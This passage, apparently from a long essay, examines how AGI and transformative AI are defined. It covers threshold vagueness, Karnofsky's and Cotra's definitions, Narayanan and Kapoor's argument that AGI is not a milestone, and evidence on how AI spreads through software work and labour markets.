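Sotala says that language models are general in that developers can train them to do an immense variety of tasks, but much less general in their ability to learn anything new while they are running. When Sotala wrote, models that could answer science questions at doctoral level also kept losing at noughts and crosses and couldn't work out what to do about it. Ten years earlier, someone told about the first ability would not have guessed that the weakness would accompany it. Sotala concludes that "human level" may not be a natural category, and that people should ask about particular abilities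 instead, such as how well a system works out something unfamiliar or what would make it dangerous. A system could become very powerful in some areas while remaining far below humans in others, so people who watch only for AGI might overlook the danger.

Plenty of AI is still narrow, and some of the narrow systems are excellent. R&D World mentions a model with 111 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by current standards, that beat the previous leading methods on a test about proteins. The word "general" is still useful for distinguishing Claude from that model, but this is the old contrast between narrow and general AI. People who contrast AGI with mundane AI usually want to draw a line somewhere among the general systems, and the existence of narrow ones doesn't help them draw it.

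Another reply is based on what developers are trying to do. OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing AGI, while companies that make image generators, such as Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, have more mundane aims. The reply's proponent accepts that "AGI" has become vague, but thinks this is because companies exploit a useful term for publicity, which is no reason to abandon it. This is a better defence, since a company can aim at something without knowing exactly what would count as achieving it, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the company has succeeded.

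A third reply is that individual abilities don't matter much, and what matters is whether a system's abilities together let it handle about as broad a class of problems as a human can. Sotala agrees that such a system would be dangerous, but thinks that less rounded systems could be dangerous too. The two positions are compatible, since this breadth could be sufficient for serious risk without being necessary.

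### Ten skills and twelve years

An invented example shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose everybody agrees on a list of ten skills, on what human level means for each, and on the year in which AI reaches it:

| Skill | Year AI reaches human level |
|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 2022 |
| Summarising a report | 2023 |
| Writing a short program | 2024 |
| Solving a hard mathematics problem | 2025 |
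| Diagnosing an illness from written notes | 2026 |
| Reading charts and clocks | 2027 |
| Running an office project for a month | 2028 |
| Choosing a good research question | 2030 |
| Learning a new job from colleagues | 2032 |
| Assembling a jigsaw puzzle from photographs | 2034 |

Someone who requires only one skill dates AGI to 2022, and someone who requires all ten dates it to 2034, even if they agree on all the facts. Requiring only one is hardly reasonable, since a system with one skill is narrow. But even if everyone requires a majority of the skills, their dates can range from 2027, when the sixth arrives, to 2034. Removing jigsaw puzzles from the list makes the latest date 2032.

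The list of tasks wouldn't stay fixed either. *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (Togelius, 2025) objects to defining AGI by most economically important tasks, because technology keeps changing which tasks those are. Monks once copied books by hand, and typesetters once had secure jobs. Taken literally, the definition has already been satisfied several times. The important tasks can also change within a few years. A 2025 model could have done many of the freelance jobs advertised online in 2022, but by 2025 customers were trying a chatbot first and advertising only what it couldn't do.

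The disagreement would be much smaller if the skills arrived close together. If AI reached human level at all ten between March and September 2028, the choice of threshold would move the date by six months at most. The size of the disagreement therefore depends on how uneven AI's abilities are and how fast they improve. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and Newsroom America reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. If one person would call a system AGI when it can do a day's work alone, and another insists on a month's work, or about 20 working days, their thresholds are a little over four doublings apart. At that pace, their dates would differ by about seventeen months. The gap could be much longer for work that depends on judgement, where models are weaker.

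### The argument from small steps

Some people are tempted to go further and conclude from all this that there is no such thing as AGI. The argument has two premises:

1. The ability of AI systems grows in small steps.
2. No small step turns a system that is not AGI into one that is.

The earliest AI programs were not AGI. By the second premise, a slightly better program wasn't AGI either, nor was the next, and the same reasoning applies after any number of improvements. It follows that no system will ever be AGI, however capable it becomes.

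The first premise is open to question. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months, even with the standard harness, and Tao's guess about the Riemann hypothesis was wrong by more than twenty years. But a defender of the argument can divide a large improvement into smaller ones, because a model changes only a little at each step of training.

The same reasoning would erase the distinction between day and night. It is day at noon, and the light changes so little from one second to the next that no single second turns day into night, so it would still be day at midnight. Philosophers have known arguments of this form since antiquity, usually with a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time, and they still disagree about what is wrong with them. Some hold that night begins at an exact second, though nobody can know which. Others think that "it is day"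 gradually becomes less true, so that many tiny losses add up to a large one. On either account midnight is night, so a distinction can have a blurred boundary and still be clear on both sides of it.

The boundary of AGI is vaguer than the boundary of night in one respect. Daylight fades along a single scale, so people who disagree about when night begins still agree that 10 p.m. is darker than 9 p.m. AI systems with uneven abilities can't always be ranked this way. If one system can prove theorems but can't run an office, and another can do the reverse, neither is obviously closer to AGI.

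Even so, a change can be real without having a date. In correspondence published by Effective Altruism Forum contributor Milan, Andrew Conner imagines people in the nineteenth century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines became far better than people at digging holes and bending metal. Dishwashers are about as good as a person and save time, while most clothes manufacturing still depends on human hands. Conner thinks it is meaningless to ask when machines outperformed humans at mechanical tasks, but the industrial revolution still happened.

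### When the vagueness matters

In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, compared AGI to the destination of a drive to the San Francisco Bay Area, which has no exact boundary. A driver leaving New York can head west for days without needing to know whether Santa Cruz is part of the Bay Area. The vagueness matters on arrival, when the driver has to choose an exit and eventually needs an address.

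In 2002, when Goertzel was looking for a book title, no AI system was close to meeting any definition of AGI, and all the definitions called for progress in the same direction. The differences between them matter now, because GPT-6 Astra meets the least demanding one and whether it meets most of the others is disputed. Just as two passengers who both ask for "the Bay Area" may need to name different towns, people discussing AGI may do better to specify which definition they mean than to argue about its true boundary.

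Some cases are clear even though the boundary of AGI is vague. A pocket calculator is not AGI, and a system that did every cognitive task better than every human would be. The vagueness also does little harm to a research programme, or to a prediction that AGI will arrive some time this century, since the choice among most definitions makes little difference on a scale of decades.

The vague boundary is a much bigger problem for a precise date, or for an announcement that AGI has arrived. Togelius points out that when somebody predicts AGI by a certain year, one listener pictures autonomous robots and another a being with godlike powers, while the speaker may only mean a chatbot that writes very good programs. In the invented example, a forecast of "AGI by 2030" is correct if AGI requires eight skills and wrong if it requires nine. A rule that took effect when AGI arrived would have the same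 problem, and the parties would have a motive to choose the count that suited them.

Vagueness also makes it easy to assume, without argument, that AGI will change the world abruptly. Togelius notes that people who hear a date for AGI tend to divide time into a before and an after, with different rules for each. That may turn out to be right, but the list of ten skills doesn't support it, since 2027 and 2028 each add one skill, just as 2023 did. Anyone who expects an abrupt change in one of those years needs to explain which skill would cause it and how.

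## Transformative AI, defined by its effects

Transformative AI is the usual alternative to AGI for people who care more about AI's effects on the world than about how closely a machine matches a human. AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* explains that "AGI" and "superintelligence" refer to abilities, whereas "transformative AI" refers to effects on human well-being, for instance through the economy or the power of states. People who use this definition don't need a list of skills or a rule for how many of them count, but they do need to decide how large the change must be. Most would also like to know beforehand whether a system will cause it.

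### Karnofsky's definition

Holden Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy's work on choosing causes in 2016, when the grant-making organisation decided to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed version. AI meets it in any of three ways:

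1. It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology, and people come to credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
2. It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of human workers.
3. It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

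Open Philanthropy judged causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply. Karnofsky therefore started from the most significant developments in history and asked whether AI could match them. It doesn't matter whether a machine has emotions or consciousness, or lacks many human abilities. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did.

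The second route, however, doesn't require any effect, because AI qualifies as soon as it could do the jobs, even if nobody uses it for them. Karnofsky accepts that neither version of his definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that meets the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too. Fixing the year at 2016 avoids Togelius's objection to OpenAI's definition, which was that the economically important tasks keep changing. But by 2040 the 2016 list may describe jobs that hardly anyone does.

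Many readers underestimated how large a change Karnofsky meant. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, attributes this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions.

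### A tenfold acceleration in growth

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI capable of making the world economy grow ten times as fast (Future of Life Institute, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Growth rose about tenfold during the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year to roughly 1%. It is now 2–3%, so the threshold is 20–30%.

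An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in this many years:

ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

| Yearly growth | Years to double | Size after ten years, from a start of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 70 | 1.10 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.34 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Cotra requires only that the AI would cause this growth if its developers sold it in a free market and people used it wherever that was profitable. It would still qualify if developers reserved it for something like military advantage and the full growth never appeared in the statistics. She had taken a similar approach in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, where she was estimating the cost of training a single model that would transform the world if copies of it were used everywhere. Such a model had to be general enough to do this, but it didn't have to be "full blown AGI".

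The "if" lets people call a system transformative before it has transformed anything. But nobody can observe an unrestricted market that doesn't exist, so the classification depends on an economic model of one. The growth version also leaves out some changes Karnofsky wanted to include. For example, a government could use AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, and so alter the course of history, while its economy grew at 1% a year.

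### Three grades of transformation

Businesses and politicians also use "transformative" for much smaller changes, such as new tools in banking. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to sort out the confusion by dividing transformative AI into three grades. All three require "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The grades differ in how much of life the change reaches and how extreme it is:

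| Grade | Change required | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible, in most important aspects of life | Electricity | Better language models, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | As above, and extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically or reverse a trend that seemed permanent | Agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most jobs or much of science |

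Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs in the highest grade. AI as important as electricity would reach only the middle grade, so two people can agree that AI will be "transformative" yet expect very different futures. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the AI of their own time could reach the lowest grade just through wider use. If so, a system can be mundane by Karnofsky's standard and still permanently change warfare or policing.

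Irreversibility alone is a poor guide to importance. Many people now think the QWERTY keyboard is poorly arranged, but typists have kept it since the nineteenth century because changing everyone's habits and equipment would be so hard. The distinction between the grades therefore has to rest mainly on the breadth and extremity of the change, which are both matters of degree. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define each grade by a technology's *potential* to cause the change, since nobody can be certain in advance that it will.

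### Automating science and filling jobs

Karnofsky later concentrated on one way AI could be transformative, which he calls PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he defines it as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system or a collection. Developers might train some AIs to write papers, others to design manufacturing processes, and others to check the work for errors or manage the rest, until people were no longer needed at any stage. Karnofsky uses the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI, because he thinks something narrower would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

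He expects such a large effect because new ideas currently depend on human minds, and the human population grows at a limited rate. AI that could produce ideas itself could also find cheaper ways to make more AI, which would then produce more ideas. Existing systems help with parts of this process, but people still limit its speed. The definition doesn't guarantee an explosion of progress, though, because it doesn't specify how much faster science has to become, and laboratories might automate their work so gradually that growth barely changed from year to year.

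In an interview transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Ben Mann described an economic Turing test, which he said he hadn't invented. An AI passes for a particular job if an employer decides to hire it after a trial of one to three months, without knowing that it is a machine. Examiners would repeat this for a representative "basket" of jobs, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation, to see whether the AI passed for half of them, weighted by money.

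Weighting jobs by wages can change the result. Imagine an economy with 60 workers who each earn $20,000 and 40 who each earn $80,000. AI that could do only the better-paid jobs would cover 40% of jobs but 73% of wages, so it would pass Mann's test. AI that could do only the lower-paid jobs would cover 60% of jobs but 27% of wages. It would fail Mann's test but could satisfy Karnofsky's second route, which accepts a majority of either jobs or wages. Karnofsky also requires the AI to cost about as much as a human worker. Mann doesn't mention the cost of running the agent, and an agent too expensive for ordinary use might still impress an employer during a trial.

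Mann prefers "transformative AI" to "AGI", which he considers a loaded term, but his interviewer introduced the same test as a way of knowing when AGI has arrived. Both descriptions are understandable, because the test measures ability and Mann treats a pass as a sign that large effects on output and employment will follow. He expects those effects to take time because institutions change slowly. If his forecast is right, the test would give an earlier warning than economic statistics.

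### General without being transformative, and the reverse

If ability and effect are really separate, it should be possible to find or imagine a case of each combination:

| | Transformative | Not transformative |
|---|---|---|
| General | A "country of geniuses in a data center", at work throughout the economy | GPT-4 in 2023 |
| Not general | Comprehensive AI services, if each is counted separately | Deep Blue |

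Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the phrase "country of geniuses" for millions of AI systems that match or surpass the world's brightest minds in virtually all cognitive fields and work 10 to 100 times faster. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report asking economists at a 2025 conference to assume that such a technology exists and work out the consequences. They called it transformative AI, although the description covers only its abilities. In the table, it counts as transformative only because people have put it to work.

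GPT-4 counts as general on an undemanding definition, such as Agüera y Arcas's. Fletcher and Khan mention the claim, made in court filings in Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI, that it was already a form of AGI. If that is right, AGI had arrived by 2023, and the world economy kept growing at about its usual pace. People with a stricter definition will move GPT-4 to the bottom row, but much more capable systems might also have modest effects for a time. In the conference volume, Ben Jones argues that even unlimited AI intelligence would leave bottlenecks, which are steps that limit the whole process however fast the others become. Innovation would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulators' approval and people's willingness to adopt the results.

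A system that could do most jobs, but that no employer yet used, would be transformative by Karnofsky's second route, which depends on what AI could do. It would not be transformative by his short definition, which depends on what AI has done. By the second route, almost any AI that matched humans across most work would be transformative.

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea of comprehensive AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects very advanced AI to be a growing range of services, and objects to the assumption that it would be a single agent with goals of its own. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for instance, might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, but only to turn one text into another. AI research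 can be a set of services too. One might interpret what a client wants, another suggest a design, and others build and test it. Together these services could automate almost any task, including developing new services, without any one of them being an AGI.

The collection as a whole is general, however, as Drexler acknowledges in his subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. It belongs in the bottom row only if each service counts as a separate system. The way developers now build AI makes this harder to defend. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the report neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The report seemed to imply that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, though Drexler may not have intended this. If a translator, a programmer and a legal assistant all run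 on Claude, they look more like three uses of one general system than three narrow systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thinks his abstract model fits the present quite well, though he hadn't anticipated technologies based on language models.

The imaginary successor to AlphaFold, which only designs medicines, would be a clearer example of transformative AI without generality. Nobody has built such a system, so the example shows only that the combination is possible. General ability and transformative effects could still occur together in most real cases, and Karnofsky expects AGI would probably be transformative.

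Deep Blue needs little argument. It beat the world chess champion in 1997, and life outside chess carried on as before.

### Baseline, period and credit

Defining transformative AI by its effects requires comparing what happens with what would have happened without AI. Suppose that growth is now 3%, that an ageing workforce would have reduced it to 1%, and that AI raises it to 15%. Growth is then fifteen times what it would have been, which meets Cotra's tenfold threshold, though it is only five times today's rate.

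History doesn't provide an agreed baseline either. Cotra describes two ways to read it. On the first, the economy has jumped between distinct modes, from hunting to farming to industry, and AI might cause another jump. On the second, growth has accelerated fairly smoothly for a very long time, running somewhat ahead of the trend during the industrial revolution. Someone who accepts the second reading would expect some acceleration even without AI, and would count only the excess as AI's effect.

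The choice of measure also matters. At 1% a year, the rate Cotra gives for the period after the industrial revolution, an economy becomes 2.2 times as large in eighty years. At 3%, it becomes more than ten times as large. Recent decades therefore already outdo the industrial revolution in the amount of growth over a lifetime, although the rate of growth hasn't risen tenfold. Output may also be the wrong thing to measure. Agrawal and his co-editors cite work by Coyle and Poquiz on how GDP misses free digital services and improvements in personalised ones, so a large change in people's lives might barely affect GDP.

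Karnofsky's definition sets no time limit. *ETAI White Paper* (2024), which attributes its definition to him, adds that the transition must happen "over a much shorter time period" than the earlier revolutions. The industrial revolution in Britain took about a century, so a change that took three centuries could qualify under the original wording but not under the newer one.

The date of arrival is also ambiguous. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that when Open Philanthropy gives a date for transformative AI, it doesn't necessarily expect the full impact by then, only that the impact will be more or less "locked in". Suppose a company builds a sufficiently powerful system in 2030, nobody can stop its spread after 2035, and world growth reaches 30% in 2045. Transformative AI arrives in 2030 by Cotra's definition, in 2035 by Muehlhauser's footnote, and in 2045 for someone who waits to see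 the effect.

Even after the change, people may disagree about how much of it AI caused. Karnofsky's first and third routes require a technology to be the most significant driver of the transition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that historians don't agree on any single technology behind the industrial revolution. Steam power is a candidate, but the change seems to have come from a cluster of technologies together with social conditions. AI might also be a cluster of technologies, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robotics.

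The problem remains even if economists know exactly what would have happened without each technology. Suppose that growth rises from 3% to 30%, but would have stayed at 3% if AI, cheap energy or better robots had been missing. Crediting each technology with the growth that depended on it would give each one the whole increase of 27 percentage points, for a total of 81. Economists could instead divide the 27 points equally, or according to how much people spent on each technology, but they couldn't use the growth figures to choose between these methods.

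## The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) conclude in *AGI is not a milestone* that nobody should treat AGI as an event to watch for. One reason they give is that a system's abilities may be a poor guide to its later effects. They had published a much longer essay, "AI as Normal Technology", the month before.

### The argument step by step

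Their reasoning comes down to three premises and two conclusions:

1. A milestone is worth watching for if people can tell when somebody has reached it and if large effects follow at once.
2. No definition of AGI meets both conditions.
3. AI has large effects only as it spreads through the economy, which takes decades and depends on human choices.
4. Therefore no level of ability brings sudden effects, and people could tell only in retrospect that a system had been AGI.
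5. Therefore a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

The first premise comes from a comparison with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, because nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else. The bomb also had immediate effects, since it helped end the Second World War and changed relations between states. Narayanan and Kapoor think many people expect AGI to be just as unmistakable and to have immediate effects, and that they are wrong about both.

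For the second premise, Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three groups. Some definitions, such as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", refer to effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that met this definition would certainly matter, but that the definition describes the state of the world. An AI that knew as much as any medical researcher still couldn't do the researcher's job if the law didn't let it run large experiments on people. A laboratory also can't imitate real workplaces well enough to show what the system could do if people allowed it.

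Other definitions refer to a system's internal processes, such as whether it understands causes or plans as people do. Researchers can't observe these directly, so they rely on behaviour, and developers keep building systems that pass the behavioural tests without human-like internal processes. The most common definitions refer only to test results. A forecasting question on the website Metaculus, for example, uses examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can improve scores on such tests without making the system more useful.

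Ben Mann's economic Turing test uses a trial in a real job, which partly answers the objection that a laboratory can't imitate real workplaces. But the test wouldn't cover jobs that the law reserves for people.

Events since 2025 support the claim that AGI is hard to observe. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that the two sides were thinking of different kinds of work. They also warned that companies would have enormous incentives to claim to have built AGI. Greg Brockman's announcement in September 2026 did not settle whether AGI had been built.

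The last step of the argument is weaker. People can have good reason to act on an event long before it has large effects. Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in December 1938. Daily life went on as before, but by the following August Albert Einstein had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about a new kind of bomb. The discovery was worth acting on because physicists could work out what it made possible. To establish that AGI is different, Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that a system's abilities are a poor basis for predicting its later effects.

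Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, but they don't apply this argument to every capability threshold. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes plans to turn their project for evaluating AI agents into an early warning system that would detect when agents reach the ability needed for large effects in a particular field. They regard such thresholds as necessary for those effects but not always sufficient. Their objection is therefore to a single threshold for all fields.

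### From invention to diffusion

The third premise rests on the history of earlier technologies. Electricity began with inventions, such as the discovery of electromagnetism. Because people don't use electricity directly, other inventors then had to develop appliances. Diffusion, the gradual spread of these appliances through homes and firms, came last. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, divides the same process into four stages for AI:

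| Stage | What changes | Example from software |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Models improve | Language models that can write code |
| Products and applications | Companies build tools around the models | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | People learn to use the tools well | Programmers replace casual "vibe coding" with more careful methods |
| Adaptation | Organisations, training and laws change | Perhaps software made for one person or team |

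Adaptation is the slowest stage. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The benefits came once they realised they could send power wherever they needed it and arrange the factory around an assembly line. That took 40 years and required new ways of hiring and training workers and new labour laws. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI will also take decades and has barely begun, even in software.

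The stages also depend on one another. In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took about twenty years to develop, because engineers had to find out on real roads what went wrong. If most useful work is more like driving than chess, developers will be able to improve AI only after people have used the previous version.

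Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish diffusion from deployment, which only makes a product available. OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new model in a day. But almost a year after it released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Newman cites a similar contrast from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Both figures predate the current coding agents and are probably much higher now.

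Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to have large effects. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, and Narayanan told the Seoul conference that AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. In their guide, they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They point to AI companions and to chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, which surprised most observers. In Karnofsky's terms, they expect transformative AI, but they expect the transformation to take decades. Narayanan also agrees with one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He thinks existing models could eventually transform the economy without further improvement, as people gradually remove the obstacles to using them.

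### More code, fewer extra releases

Software is a good test of the third premise because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who was using which AI tools. They then matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately.

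The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, a second kind of tool writes code alongside the programmer, and a third carries out whole tasks alone. With all three, the effect shrank as the work got closer to a finished product:

| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
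| Pull requests (changes ready for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers saved 180% more sets of code changes but released only 30% more software. People still had to review the code, combine it with the rest of the program and decide whether to release it.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without more of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which is fairly close to that extreme. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weight on both inputs, shows what this implies. If *A* is the work that AI speeds up and *H* is the human effort that follows, both starting at 1, output is:

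(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising *A* to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1 increases output by 24%, and raising *A* without limit increases it by only 26%. In this model, further improvements in AI for writing code soon add almost nothing to output unless AI also takes over some of the reviewing or writes code that needs less of it.

Narayanan gives a similar explanation. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, with the rest spent on deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If that third took no time, a team could complete at most 1.5 times as much.

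Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

These results are good evidence that downstream human work limits what AI achieves, at least in software, where AI use is most advanced, but weaker evidence that the limit will last for decades. The effect on finished software had already tripled within about four years, from a 10% increase in releases with autocomplete alone. The study also leaves out programs that companies write for their own use, so it would miss much of the adaptation Narayanan imagines, in which each team makes its own software.

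### Young workers and national productivity

The labour market offers a broader but less precise test. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many US employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

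They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and it rose by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

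1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

The same gap had been 15% a year earlier. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. If AI is the cause, some of its effects take much less than decades. Hiring may change long before the rest of the organisation does, because a firm can stop recruiting juniors without redesigning anything.

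Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a less likely explanation.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures from jobs, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The agency used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs where AI could more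 easily replace people (from 3.2% to 3%). The rate also fell from 2.5% to 1.9% in jobs that involve a lot of coding, but employers may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic, when it rose above 5%.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one counts how many people hold jobs and the other how many start them. The Canadian age group is also much wider, so a fall among new graduates could be hard to see in it. The Bank of Canada has found a pattern closer to the American one, in which unemployed workers have more difficulty getting highly exposed jobs while workers leave exposed and less exposed jobs at similar rates. But the Bank measures the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it.

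The national figures are less dramatic. US nonfarm output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. If that difference lasted a decade, an hour's work would produce about 7% more than at the old rate. AI can be responsible for only part of the faster growth, which began before most firms had any generative AI.

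These figures are evidence against the prediction that today's models would transform the whole economy within a few years. They can't confirm that diffusion takes decades, since ChatGPT is only four years old. Productivity may also rise faster once firms have reorganised, as it did with electricity. Until then, the figures would look ordinary whether reorganising took ten years or forty.

### Three objections

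Newman suggests that supporters of short timelines would argue that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas people had to adapt the job to earlier technologies. Factory owners, for example, had to redesign their buildings around electric motors. An AI could learn a firm's procedures, connect itself to the old software and train the staff. Even if most firms hesitated, a few start-ups or lightly regulated countries might go ahead and outcompete the rest.

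Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of the obstacles lie outside the AI, so a more capable system can't remove them. New medical treatments need trials that often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. US air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its high cost is well known. They also expect safety concerns to slow adoption. One AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

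This reply is convincing about trials and laws, but less so about the other obstacles on their list, such as building products, connecting systems and retraining workers, because a sufficiently capable AI could do most of this work. At present, unreliability limits how much of it AI can take on. Narayanan's research group compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or might fail unpredictably at any of them. A firm could safely give the first agent the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did.

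Another objection is that history is a poor guide to a technology that replaces judgement as well as effort. People still had to decide what to do with steam engines and spreadsheets. A machine that could also make those decisions would have no precedent, so nobody could assume that it would spread at the same speed as earlier technologies or leave people with new jobs.

Narayanan answers that AI hasn't replaced people's judgement, even where it does their tasks well. Machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable since. The number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that there would soon be almost none. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. He thinks AI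 will keep improving fastest at tasks with checkable answers, while people decide what is worth doing and whether the result is good.

The examples show that automating part of a job need not reduce employment in it, but not what would happen if AI could do the rest as well. The evidence on judgement is mixed. METR's finding in November 2026 that models couldn't design a useful new test of AI supports Narayanan. But he had told the Seoul conference that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, and four months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof fits his account of where AI improves fastest, because mathematics has checkable answers, but it makes creativity look less secure as a human speciality.

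The remaining objection is that "normal" would be an odd word for a world like the one a forum contributor imagined, in which company bosses leave high-level strategy to AI, even if that world came about gradually.

Narayanan agrees, and told the conference that a future in which AI owned and ran companies, and hired and fired people, would be "already dystopian", whatever values the AI had. He thinks people can prevent it, but that doing so will take policy and political effort. The guide makes the same point more generally when it calls the view of AI as normal technology "as much a prescription as a prediction". Newman likewise reduces the position to one prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and one choice to keep people in charge.

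However, a recommendation isn't evidence that people will follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that businesses will keep people in control because poorly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes. That is plausible while the mistakes are common, but the incentive to supervise AI would weaken as it became more reliable, especially for a firm whose competitors had already stopped checking.

### What the two camps agree on

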